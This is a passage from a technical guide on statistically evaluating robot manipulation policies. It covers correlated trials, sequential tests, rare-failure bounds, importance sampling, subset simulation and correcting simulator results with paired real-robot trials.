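Both intervals assume that the trials are independent, but real trials rarely are. An operator might set up a scene once and run it ten times, or one person might place all the parcels in their usual way. In continuous running, each pick starts with the bin as the last pick left it, while the motors warm up and the daylight changes. Trials that share a set-up tend to have similar outcomes, so ten of them provide less information than ten independent trials.

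The usual correction replaces n with an effective sample size. If each set-up contributes m trials,

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the outcomes within a set-up are. It is 0 if knowing the set-up tells you nothing about the outcome, and 1 if all trials in a set-up end the same way.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues published results from which ρ can be estimated. With one policy, their robot tried to fold a shirt five times from each of five starting conditions and succeeded in 18 of the 25 runs. It succeeded in all 15 runs from three of the starts but in only 3 of 10 from the other two. Depending on how those three successes divide between the two difficult starts, ρ is between 0.57 and 0.75, and the 25 runs give as much information as six to eight independent ones. With seven independent runs, the exact interval for the success rate widens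 from 51–88% to about 29–96%. Five starts are too few to estimate ρ precisely, and the correction applies only if they represent a wider range of starts. No correction is needed if the robot will only ever meet those five, equally often.

For the parcel arm, suppose (as an illustration) that the 300 clean trials came from 30 set-ups of ten.

| ρ | Effective number of trials | Upper 95% bound on the event probability |
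|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 207 | 1.4% |
| 0.2 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

An assessor who sees no hazardous events cannot estimate ρ from the trials, because every outcome is the same. The assessor can borrow a value from something that does vary, such as missed grasps or how close the arm came to the walkway, though hazardous motions may cluster more strongly than either. A more cautious option is to count each set-up as one trial. It is usually better to change the set-up more often. At ρ = 0.2, 100 set-ups of three trials give as much information as 214 independent trials, twice as much as 30 set-ups of ten.

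No such correction helps if something affects all the trials at once. Kress-Gazit and colleagues' shirt policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four of its starts. After their lab was reorganised, they ran it again from the same four starts, and it failed in all eight new runs. If its success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400. Neither session alone would have revealed that the policy was so sensitive to the room, which is another reason to spread trials over several days and sites.

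### Stopping early without fooling yourself

Trials are slow, so evaluators are tempted to look at results as they arrive and stop once the answer seems clear. An ordinary test doesn't allow for this because it assumes the number of trials was fixed in advance. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) simulated pairs of equally good policies and applied Barnard's test, a standard comparison of two success rates, after every trial. The test wrongly declared one policy better more often than the 5% they had allowed.

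Their own method, STEP, is a sequential test, so it sets the total risk of a false result in advance and spreads it over each check of the results. The evaluator chooses that risk, say 5%, and the maximum number of trials per policy, say 50. Before the first trial, software works out which pairs of success counts would stop the test after each trial. In Snyder and colleagues' experiments, the cumulative risk allowed grew by the same amount at each step, which would be 0.1 percentage points in this example. If the counts never meet a stopping condition, the test ends without a decision.

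The team applied STEP to results from real robots. One policy folded a towel in 56% of 50 trials, and a version trained for longer did so in 92%. STEP would have declared the second version better after 19 trials of each. Raising the maximum from 50 to 500 trials would have delayed the decision only to the 23rd, so an evaluator loses little by allowing for a long test. STEP reached no decision on a closer pair, two general-purpose policies that put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each. Snyder and colleagues estimate that detecting a gap of that size requires allowing up to about 500 trials per policy, while researchers typically run between 10 and 60.

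STEP's reported saving of "up to 32%" is relative to earlier sequential tests. Across three simulated tasks, STEP needed a total of 392 trials per policy, while the two earlier methods needed 554 and 578. A fixed plan of 500 trials per task would have used 1,500.

STEP accepts only success or failure, which discards a lot. A policy that completes nine-tenths of a task scores the same as one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to any score between 0 and 1 with a method called N-SCORE. It keeps a running measure of evidence, X, that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the evaluator multiplies X by

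1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the software sets using earlier trials only. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore stop as soon as it does. If ξ were fixed at 0.5 and the new policy scored 0.4 higher every time, X would grow by a factor of 1.2 per pair and pass 20 at the 17th.

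They replayed results from the Toyota study, in which two policies each attempted five tasks 50 times on real robots, for 500 runs in all. N-SCORE, which used the share of subtasks completed, needed 286 runs to compare the policies, while STEP, which used only success or failure, needed 376. In simulation, N-SCORE needed 598 of 2,000 runs and STEP needed 1,280. On hardware, most of the savings seem to come from the graded scores, since an older sequential method that also accepts them needed only 260 runs. Like STEP, N-SCORE relies on independent trials.

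These tests show which policy is better, but they don't bound the rate of a rare hazard. If one policy swings over the walkway once in 1,000 picks and another once in 2,000, a comparison of a few hundred trials is almost certainly too small to detect the difference. Graded scores, such as the arm's clearance from the walkway, don't solve this problem, because the policy with the better average might still swing over the walkway more often.

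A sequential rule also can't reduce the number of event-free trials needed to show with 95% confidence that a policy's event probability is below 1%. A policy with a 1% event probability gets through n trials without an event with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. Any rule that accepted a policy after fewer event-free trials would accept such a policy more than 5% of the time. Stopping early saves trials only when events appear soon enough to reject the claim.

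### How researchers test in practice

Most papers report too few trials, and describe them too thinly, for an assessor to reuse the results. Kress-Gazit and colleagues found that papers commonly give a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the definition of success. In Abuelsamen's survey of robots with multi-fingered hands, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), 89 of 113 papers on learned methods reported experiments on a real robot, and 19 of those did not give the number of trials. Among papers that gave a count for each task or condition, the most common count was 10 and the median was 15. The share of papers that state a trial count has risen from three-fifths before 2025 to two-thirds since, but the counts have not grown. Abuelsamen warns that the survey may have missed some reported counts. Another survey, *Dexterous Robotic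 Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), also finds that papers typically report 10 to 20 real trials per condition, without confidence intervals.

Abuelsamen notes that 20 trials per method are too few to statistically distinguish two methods whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points. The survey proposes about 100 real trials per task and condition to estimate a success rate to within ten percentage points either way, or 57 matched pairs to detect a 20-point difference between policies. That is a lot of testing for a research paper but feasible for a product. Abuelsamen reports that one automated test rig completed about 850 episodes in 24 hours with three human interventions. At that rate, 300 trials would take a working day.

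Small samples make hazard rates especially hard to estimate. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had an evaluator record whether the robot collided with anything during each attempt to flip and serve a pancake. One policy served the pancake in 11 of 17 runs and collided in two. Another served it in only 4 of 23 runs and never collided, but 23 runs without a collision are still consistent with a collision probability of 12%.

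The largest recent effort, *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), ranks policies rather than estimating how often they behave hazardously. It uses a network of evaluators at seven universities who all have the same model of arm. An evaluator requests two policies from a central server without being told which they are, arranges any scene, invents a task and runs both policies from closely matched starts. The evaluator then gives each a progress score from 0 to 100 and says which was better and why. After 612 such comparisons, the server's ranking of seven policies was closer to that of an exhaustive evaluation than the conventional approach's ranking was. The blind pairing and the variety of scenes are both worth copying.

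But a ranking does not show how often a policy fails, and tasks chosen by the evaluators are not a sample of the conditions in any particular workplace. Abuelsamen also criticises the study for giving neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. The study ran 4,284 episodes, an average of 612 per policy. If the evaluators had also checked for a defined hazardous event and seen none in 612 independent trials of a policy, the upper bound on its rate of that event would have been about 0.5% for the mix of scenes they chose.

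### Bounding failures and violations together

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for buyers who cannot inspect a policy. The vendor supplies a sealed program that maps observations to actions. An episode counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or if its accumulated safety cost exceeds a budget, so a policy can't pass by standing still or by reaching the goal recklessly. After k failures in N episodes, the bound on the failure probability is the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k. This is the Clopper–Pearson limit again, which a spreadsheet can calculate.

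They ran 10,000 simulated episodes per setting and accepted a policy only if the bound was at most 5% at 90% confidence. Because they tested each policy under several levels of noise, they divided the 10% allowance for error among the settings. An assessor who wants joint bounds on several hazards from the same trials has to divide the allowance among the hazards. For 95% confidence overall on three hazards, each bound needs 98.3% confidence, which raises the bound after 300 clean trials from 1.0% to 1.4%.

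One simulated car failed in 4.6% of episodes, which was below the limit, but GS and colleagues rejected its policy because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1%, above the limit. In another environment, a policy reached its goal in all 10,000 episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 10.6% of them. The best policy there failed in 2.9% of episodes under ideal conditions and in 68% once the team added strong random noise to its observations and actions, so a bound for one set of conditions was of little use under the other.

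The bound holds only if episodes are independent and have the same failure probability. A simulator can meet this condition by resetting completely and drawing a new start and new noise each time. A real cell can only approximate it, and at one trial a minute, 10,000 trials would take 167 hours. GS and colleagues have not yet tested the method in a real deployment. Their definition of failure is also too loose for an assessor to use for a hazardous-event rate. With a budget of 100, an episode can accumulate a good deal of safety cost and still pass, but a single swing over the walkway should count as a failure.

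### What a few hundred trials can catch

If a policy causes a hazardous event in one trial out of 100, 300 independent trials have a 95% chance of showing at least one. If it causes one in 1,000, the chance is 26%. Trials are therefore good at finding failures that are more common than about one in a few hundred, and a robot whose policy has such failures should not operate near people without strong safeguards.

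The glare failure from the earlier illustration is far rarer. The robot swings once per 1,000 glossy parcels under glare, and only two of its 120 picks an hour involve such a parcel, so the failure happens once in 60,000 picks. A random sample of 300 picks would include about five such parcels and have a 0.5% chance of catching a swing.

An assessor who already suspects glare can do better by running all 300 trials on glossy parcels under a bright lamp. If none causes an event, the probability of an event is under 1% per such parcel, and at two an hour these parcels contribute less than 0.02 events an hour. This bound is 60 times tighter than the 1.2 an hour from the general trials, but it covers only that kind of scene and excludes any hazards that nobody thought to test.

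All of these figures assume that people ran the trials honestly and carefully, and small lapses can matter more than the choice of interval. The most common lapse is probably hand-picking the starts. The shirt-folding policy would have scored 100% on three of its five starts and 30% on the other two, so a team that preferred neat-looking shirts could have reported a perfect result without misreporting any run. A report that calls its starts "representative" without saying how the team chose them is a warning sign.

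Unreported retries are harder to spot. Suppose an operator reruns any trial that goes badly, because the parcel was crooked or the camera had slipped, and records only the second attempt. A policy with a 5% event probability then appears to have a probability of 0.25%, because an event is recorded only when it occurs in both attempts. The number of trials started should match the number reported, and the robot's log is usually enough to check this.

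A developer can also tune the policy on the test. Suppose ten versions of a policy all have a 5% event probability, and the developer gives each 60 trials and keeps the best. The chance that at least one version finishes its trials without an event is 38%, and that result would seem to support a claim of "under 5%". Retraining on the failures and repeating the same 60 starts is worse, because the policy may learn those particular scenes. The developer can avoid both problems by choosing the version first, then drawing starts that no one has used in development and testing only that version on them.

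## Estimating rare failures in simulation

The glare failure in the earlier illustration happens once in 60,000 picks. At one trial a minute, a real robot would need six weeks of round-the-clock testing to make that many picks, and it would probably swing over the walkway only once or twice. A simulator can run many copies of the robot at once without endangering anyone. The assessor can also make glossy parcels and low sun more common in the simulation than they are in reality, then correct the estimate for the difference. Only real trials can show whether the real robot fails as often as the simulated one.

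### The cost of plain sampling

In plain Monte Carlo sampling, the assessor draws scenes at random from the operating conditions, runs the policy in each and reports the share of runs that fail. If the true failure probability is p, the estimate from N runs has a relative error (its standard deviation divided by p) of

c = √[(1 − p) / (Np)]

so for small p the number of runs needed is about

N ≈ 1 / (p c²)

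Measuring a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 10% takes 10⁸ runs, which would produce about 100 failures. Three million runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the probability is below 10⁻⁶, but not how far below. A target of 10⁻⁶ per pick is not extreme, because a robot making 120 picks an hour would still average 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ hazardous events per hour.

Kim ran 30,000 simulated picks in under 14 hours on one graphics card. At that speed, 10⁸ runs would take one card about five years, or a hundred cards 19 days. A large developer could do that once, but not after every update. However, *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) points out that the error of plain sampling does not depend on how many quantities vary from scene to scene. Plain sampling is slow but hard to get wrong, so engineers often use it to check faster methods.

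### Importance sampling

Importance sampling simulates dangerous scenes more often than they occur, then gives each one less weight in the estimate. For the glossy parcels described earlier, we assume that nothing else makes the arm swing. One pick in 60 involves a glossy parcel under glare, and in one in 1,000 of those picks, the arm ends up over the walkway.

1. Write down how often each kind of scene occurs in real operation. This is the nominal distribution, P.
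2. Choose a different distribution to draw from, called the proposal, q. Here, half of the simulated picks involve a glossy parcel under glare.
3. Run the policy on scenes drawn from q and record the failures.
4. Give each run the weight w = P/q, also called the likelihood ratio. A glossy pick gets (1/60) / (1/2) = 1/30, and any other pick gets (59/60) / (1/2) ≈ 1.97.
5. Add up the weights of the failed runs and divide by the total number of runs:

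estimate = (w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + w_N I_N) / N

where I is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise.

In 100,000 runs, about 50,000 picks are of glossy items, and 50 of those fail. The estimated failure rate is 50 × (1/30) / 100,000, or one in 60,000, which is correct. Its relative error is about 14%. Plain sampling would produce one or two failures in 100,000 runs and would need 3 million runs for the same precision.

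The correction works because a scene that q makes 30 times more frequent counts for a thirtieth as much, so the two effects cancel on average. It requires only that q give some probability to every scene that can occur and lead to failure. Eshra and Papakonstantinou (2025) explain in *Gradient-Free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* that with the ideal proposal, every draw is a failure and the estimate has no random error. However, writing down that proposal requires already knowing p.

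Often the randomness enters throughout a run, for example as sensor noise or pushes at each time step. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, let the proposal depend on the current state of the system, so that it can push a leaning pendulum further in the direction it already leans. The weight of a whole run is then a product over its T time steps:

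w = [d(x₁|s₁) / q(x₁|s₁)] × … × [d(x_T|s_T) / q(x_T|s_T)]

where x is the disturbance, s the state and d the nominal distribution of disturbances. The terms for the robot's motion and the policy's actions appear in both P and q, so they cancel, and the assessor can treat the policy as a sealed box. The drawback is that small ratios compound. If every step has a weight of 1.05, a run of 200 steps has a weight of about 17,000, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate.

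### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

A proposal distribution can produce many failures and still give a badly wrong estimate of the failure probability. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a system that can fail in two directions when the proposal covers only one.

To illustrate their example with numbers, suppose a policy's error in locating a parcel follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The arm enters the walkway if the error is more than 4.5 cm to the right or 4 cm to the left. The probabilities are 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ respectively, or 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ in total. An assessor who has seen only right-hand failures centres the proposal distribution 4.5 cm to the right. After 10,000 runs the estimate is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, roughly a tenth of the true value,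 with an apparent relative error of 2%. The data contain no sign of the mistake, and more runs would only shrink the apparent error.

The estimate is still formally unbiased, but only because of draws that no assessor will ever see. About once in 10¹⁷ runs, a draw would land among the left-hand failures, and its weight of more than a trillion would correct the average.

Delecki and colleagues' experiments include a real case of this. On four simulated systems, they compared three methods: plain sampling, a common method whose proposal does not depend on the state, and their own method, whose proposal does. They made ten estimates with each method, using 50,000 runs per estimate. The table gives the average error and its spread.

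| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Same proposal in every state | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum that must stay upright | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | −39% ± 99% | −54% ± 5% | −4% ± 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | +15% ± 36% | −22% ± 11% | −2% ± 13% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | +30% ± 55% | −18% ± 50% | −5% ± 27% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | +39% ± 88% | +63% ± 175% | +6% ± 10% |

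The pendulum can fall left or right, and the common method learned to push it only one way, so it found about half the failure probability. Its ten estimates agreed closely with one another, which an assessor could have mistaken for evidence of accuracy. The state-dependent proposal did much better on all four systems, but none of them is a learned robot policy. The reference values for these systems come from plain samples of ten million runs. For the pendulum, that means about 200 failures and an error of 7%, so a reader of the table cannot distinguish an error of 4% from none.

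Failure regions become easier to miss as failures become rarer. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports that, in a test problem with three failure regions, a proposal distribution with thin tails missed the third region and gave a biased estimate.

A proposal can also be too narrow. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) shows that fitting a proposal closely to known failures can leave the estimate with infinite variance, because failures just outside the fitted area get enormous weights. On five of the paper's seven test problems, an unconstrained version of its method gave zero or no valid number in at least 19 of 20 attempts. The zeros are more dangerous because a reader could mistake them for evidence that the system is safe.

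The usual protection is a defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share λ of the runs from the nominal distribution so that no weight can exceed 1/λ. Lorek and colleagues cite 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range for λ. The mixture limits how much any one run can distort the estimate, but it finds the missing failures no faster than plain sampling would. With λ = 0.1 and 100,000 runs, the parcel example includes 10,000 nominal runs, which have only a 27% chance of containing a left-hand failure. If one appears, its weight of 10 adds 10⁻⁴ to the estimate, about three times the true total. Large jumps in the estimate between repeated studies are therefore a warning that the proposal has missed some failures.

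Arief and colleagues are more cautious and estimate an upper bound on the probability of failure. They train a classifier to draw a boundary that contains every failure, then estimate the probability that a scene falls inside it. The bound is guaranteed only if the policy also fails in any scene more extreme than one where it fails. That assumption is reasonable for a car that brakes too late, but a vision policy might fail in moderate glare and recover in strong glare, when the camera shortens its exposure.

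### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

Multilevel splitting expresses one very small probability as a product of larger ones. Engineers call one version subset simulation, which Au and Beck developed for tall buildings and bridges in earthquakes. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the idea to much older methods for simulating rare events.

For the parcel arm, the assessor could score each run by how close the arm came to the walkway. The procedure starts with 1,000 ordinary scenes and keeps the 100 in which the arm came closest, say within 30 cm. Small random changes to those 100 scenes, such as moving the parcel or the lamp, produce 900 new ones. The software accepts a change with a probability that depends on how common the new scene is in real operation, and rejects it if the arm no longer comes within 30 cm. The assessor then keeps the closest 100 of these 1,000 scenes,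 which sets a stricter distance, and repeats the process until enough runs reach the walkway. In symbols,

p = P(F₁) × P(F₂|F₁) × … × P(F_L|F_{L−1})

where F₁ is "within 30 cm" and F_L is the hazardous event.

Suppose, as an illustration, that there are six levels, each with probability 0.1 and 1,000 runs. The product is 10⁻⁶. If all the runs are independent, the squared relative errors of the levels add up:

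c² ≈ 6 × (1 − 0.1) / (1,000 × 0.1) = 0.054, so c ≈ 23%

Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs to match the precision reached here with 6,000. Zuev demonstrates the method by estimating the probability that the sum of two random numbers is unusually large. The true probability is 10⁻¹⁰, and the estimate from 9,100 runs was 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰.

In practice, splitting is less precise than this formula suggests, because scenes made by changing the same parent resemble one another. If the 1,000 runs at each level after the first give only as much precision as 300 independent runs, the relative error in the illustration rises from 23% to 40%.

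Splitting can also miss a failure region. Lorek and colleagues used it to estimate the probability that a normally distributed number lies more than four standard deviations from zero on either side, which is 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. With the same budget, the estimates varied by 52% for subset simulation, 60% for a related splitting method and 41% for plain sampling. Splitting probably did worse because a chain of small changes that starts on one side rarely crosses to the other.

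Importance splitting depends on the score given to each state. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) describes the ideal score as one that is higher in states from which the rare event is more likely. It also finds that existing ways of constructing the score fail when the rare event depends on unlikely timing. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) adds that efficiency depends strongly on where the levels are placed.

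Distance to the walkway is a good score for failures where the arm drifts off course, but a poor one for failures caused by glare, because the arm moves normally with glossy parcels until the network detects an edge that isn't there. The 100 runs that come closest to the walkway at the first level might all involve heavy parcels that pull the arm slightly outwards. Splitting would then refine the estimate for heavy parcels and discard the runs with glossy ones.

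### Evidence from simulated and real robots

Much of the work on robots follows earlier tests of self-driving cars. Feng and colleagues published a test environment in 2021 that mixes ordinary traffic with deliberately difficult behaviour, and a reinforcement-learning method for validating safety in 2023. By 2026 they were using similar ideas to train a driving policy that takes over in risky situations.

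*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) extends that line of work to other robots, including a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2. At each step, the simulator places a bump or hollow in front of the robot, chosen from 10,000 possibilities. The criticality model, a small network trained on earlier runs, scores how risky each one would be at that moment. If any score is high enough, the proposal gives more probability to the riskier ones, but still spreads 1% of the probability evenly over all 10,000. The weight of a run is the product of its steps' weights.

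He and colleagues estimate from 119,990 weighted runs that the original policy fails in 3.58 × 10⁻⁴ of runs, or about one in 2,800. Plain sampling would have produced about 43 failures in that many runs, with a relative error of 15%. The weighted runs contained at least 681 failures, since a later version of the policy avoided 681 of the original's failures in matched runs. The estimate is still less precise than one based on 681 equally weighted failures, because a few large weights can account for much of the total.

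The criticality model's scores rank scenes but are not probabilities. The estimate is still unbiased because the weights use the actual sampling probabilities, but a poor ranking makes it less precise. If the model rates a dangerous bump as safe, the proposal may draw it a hundred times too rarely. He and colleagues also use the same model to choose training data and to decide when a specialist policy takes over. If the model underrates the danger of some terrain, the robot could therefore be badly trained on it, the specialist could fail to take over there, and the test could miss the problem.

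Their definition of failure covers more than hazardous events. It includes falls and hard collisions, but also getting stuck and not finishing the course in time. An assessor would need to count the falls separately.

He and colleagues used the same method on a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate. They drew 50 starting positions from a proposal distribution and weighted the outcomes, which gave a failure rate of 11.2% for the original policy and 3.7% for the improved one. The weights were so uneven that their effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), was only 12.4. The 95% interval for the improved policy runs from 1.3% to 6.6%, whereas even 50 ordinary trials without a failure would give an exact upper limit of 7.1%. Importance sampling can give a tighter interval, but these limits come from resampling the 50 recorded trials, which cannot account for kinds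 of failure that did not occur in them, so it would be safer to treat 6.6% as optimistic.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, offer a bound that holds for any finite number of runs. They first explore the starting states with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts where failures lie and how uncertain each prediction is. They then enclose the predicted failures in a simple shape, draw a share α of the runs from it, and take the rest from the nominal distribution. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

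Z̄ + √[2V ln(2/β) / N] + [7 ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))] × [1 / (1 − α)]

where Z̄ is the weighted estimate and V the sample variance of the weighted outcomes.

They applied this to a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights. With a million runs, the bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain sampling and a true value of about 0.0137. The Gaussian process missed some failures, but the bound remained valid because the nominal share covered them.

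A failure probability of over 1% is not rare, however, and the last term of the formula makes the bound loose for rarer events. At 95% confidence and with the paper's α of 0.15, that term is about 10/N even if no run fails, whereas plain sampling with no failures gives a bound of 3/N. To show that a probability is below 10⁻⁶, this method would need at least 10 million runs, over three times as many as plain sampling would need if no run failed. The method is more useful for tightening a bound when failures do appear.

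### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Many testing tools look for failures without estimating how often they happen. Huck and colleagues, for example, trained a simulated worker to collide with a robot. Delecki and colleagues note that such searches tend to converge on a single failure, often the most likely or the most severe, and leave the others unexplored. The failures help developers fix the policy, but one found in ten minutes of searching may happen once a week or once a century.

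Kim's ROBOGATE searches for the boundary between success and failure, so the second stage of the Franka tests, which had as many runs as the first, covered only conditions with middling success rates. This is a good way to learn which combinations of weight and friction cause failures, but the pooled success rate of 48.6% depends on how Kim divided the runs between the stages. If the second stage had had three times as many runs with the same success rate, the pooled rate would have been 56.2%.

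Reweighting can turn such data into a rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the boundary region contains a fifth of the nominal distribution and that all second-stage runs fall inside it. Over both stages, 60% of the runs are inside the region and 40% are outside. Each run inside then gets a weight of 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, and each run outside gets 0.8/0.4 = 2. Kim also sampled part of the region more densely, and that part would need its own weights. The second stage alone can't give a rate, because all its runs are inside the region and all its scenes have at least one obstacle.

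According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), importance sampling needs many examples of failures to determine where to sample. A sensible order is to search widely for failures first, build a proposal distribution that covers every kind found, and then estimate the failure probability from new runs drawn from that distribution.

### Large policies that work from images

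The Go2 policy is a small network with 48 inputs and no camera. In simulation, He and colleagues also tested two large vision-language-action models, but they counted those failures directly. The original policies failed in 1.9% and 14.4% of episodes. Estimating a one-in-a-million failure rate for such a policy is much harder.

One difficulty is the size of the policy's input. A colour image of 384 by 384 pixels contains 442,368 values, and nobody can write down how probable each possible image is. In practice, the assessor can describe the scene with a few numbers, reweight those, and let the simulator draw the image. This method doesn't need the probabilities of the policy's actions, which are hard to obtain from some large models. But the assessor can only make something more frequent if the description includes it. For the banana task, He and colleagues described the scene with eight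 image coordinates for the banana and the plate, so their proposal could not favour glare. Adding more numbers can make the estimate less precise. Delecki and colleagues warn that the variance of importance sampling grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions unless the proposal is well designed.

When a policy draws random numbers to choose its motions, those draws can also cause rare failures. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of such events in large generative models. They alter the parameters of a copy of the model until the rare event becomes common, then use that copy as the proposal distribution. They tested the method on models with up to 2.6 billion parameters and events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. The method covers only randomness in the model's actions, so someone assessing a robot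 would still have to sample the scenes.

Splitting methods need a measure of how close the policy is to failing, and so do extreme-value methods, which extrapolate from near misses. Image-based policies usually have no natural measure of this kind. A criticality model can learn one, but only from failures that have already occurred.

Finally, estimating rare failures in simulation requires a policy that usually succeeds in the simulator. Kim tested seven vision-language-action models on 68 simulated industrial scenes, and all of them failed every time. One of them, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, had succeeded in 97.65% of runs in the simulator that matched its training data.

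### Choosing how often each scene occurs

Every method above requires someone to choose a nominal distribution. For the Go2, the distribution is uniform over bumps and hollows up to 10 cm high or deep, with a new one drawn at every step. Few factory floors are like that, so the rate of 3.58 × 10⁻⁴ applies only to this artificial terrain.

If the assumed frequency of a scene is wrong, the estimated frequency of failures in that scene is wrong by the same factor. For example, if glossy parcels under glare make up four picks in 60 instead of one, the glare failure is four times as common. The assessor can correct the estimate without new simulations by changing the weight of a glossy pick from 1/30 to 4/30. The same 50 failures then give an estimate of one swing in 15,000 picks. This recalculation works for any distribution that the original proposal covered well.

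Errors in the spread of a quantity can distort the estimated failure probability much more. In the parcel example, right-hand failures have a probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ if the standard deviation of the position error is 1 cm. If the standard deviation is really 1.1 cm, the probability is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, about six times higher. Extra runs cannot reduce this distortion, because the simulator would keep drawing from the wrong distribution.

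About 200 real measurements would give the standard deviation to within 10%. They would not show whether errors as large as 4.5 cm still follow the normal curve, which predicts an error that large to the right only once in 300,000 picks. The assessor should recalculate the estimate under several distributions that fit the site's records, and report the range. In this example, a range from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure with a stated error of 2%.

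## Correcting simulated results with real trials

A simulation can present every scene as often as it occurs at the site and still give the wrong failure rate, because the simulated robot may succeed in a scene where the real one fails. More simulated runs cannot reveal this, so the assessor has to test the real robot in some of the same scenes and count how often the results differ.

### Why a simulated rate is not a real one

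Contact is hard to simulate. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) explains that most simulators treat objects as rigid bodies with simplified surfaces, and approximate friction and stiffness to limit computation. A simulated parcel keeps its shape when the gripper closes on it, whereas a real carton dents and its wrap may slide. Real motors are also less precise than simulated ones, so the same command can produce a different force.

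For a policy that relies on cameras, the simulated images matter as much as the simulated physics. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists photorealistic rendering among the remaining problems. To reproduce the glare failure, a simulator would have to show how low sun reflects off plastic wrap into one particular camera. If it renders the wrap as dull, the arm will never swing, however many runs are simulated.

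Most simulations are probably least accurate in how they model people. Kim's simulated picks included no people, and Huck and colleagues simulated a worker who deliberately tried to get hit. Neither simulation represents someone who leans over a bin to free a jammed parcel. A simulated rate is therefore least reliable for the hours when a person is within the robot's reach.

A small Norwegian study shows how an error in perception can undermine simulated failure probabilities. In *Towards a framework for evaluation of spatial uncertainty for risk-based robotic decision-making*, Ening, Mohammed and Utne (2025) wanted to warn operators of underwater robots when a planned grasp was likely to fail. They simulated 1,000 pick-and-place operations with random errors in the robot's estimate of the part's position, then trained a simple classifier to predict success from the uncertainty of that estimate.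 The classifier was right 67% of the time, compared with 64% for always predicting success. Its probabilities were accurate for the safest tenth of operations (90% predicted success, 89% observed) but poor for the riskiest tenth (9% predicted, 37% observed).

The team then took six position estimates from 3D camera images of a real brass pump part and gave them to the simulated robot. The classifier predicted four successes, but all six simulated operations failed. For each image, the perception software had produced 50 candidate positions that were close together, which made the estimates look reliable, but they were offset from the true position. Six simulated operations are too few to establish a failure rate, but they were enough to show that the classifier was not ready for this camera.

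### Adding the average difference

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for such errors with a method called SureSim. It uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. The assessor draws scenes at random from the operating conditions, simulates all of them, and runs a random subset on the real robot too. In its simplest form, the estimate is

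(f₁ + … + f_N) / N + [(y₁ − g₁) + … + (y_n − g_n)] / n

where f₁ to f_N are the results of the simulation-only trials, and yᵢ and gᵢ are the real and simulated results of the i-th pair. The second term is the average real-minus-simulated difference. SureSim's main version also includes the paired simulations in the first average, which makes better use of the data.

As an illustration, suppose the parcel arm fails in 10% of 2,000 simulated picks. The assessor also runs 100 paired picks:

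| | Fails in simulation | Succeeds in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on the real robot | 8 | 6 |
| Succeeds on the real robot | 1 | 85 |

The real robot failed 14 times and the simulated one 9 times, so the average difference is 5 percentage points and the corrected failure rate is 10% + 5% = 15%.

The variance of the estimate is approximately

(variance of simulated results) / N + (variance of the differences) / n

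Here the variance is 0.09/2,000 + 0.0675/100 = 0.00072, which gives an approximate 95% interval of 15% ± 5.3 points. The 100 real picks alone would give 14% ± 6.8 points, and matching the corrected estimate's precision with real picks alone would take about 167. Running a million simulated picks instead of 2,000 would raise that figure only to 178, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the pairs.

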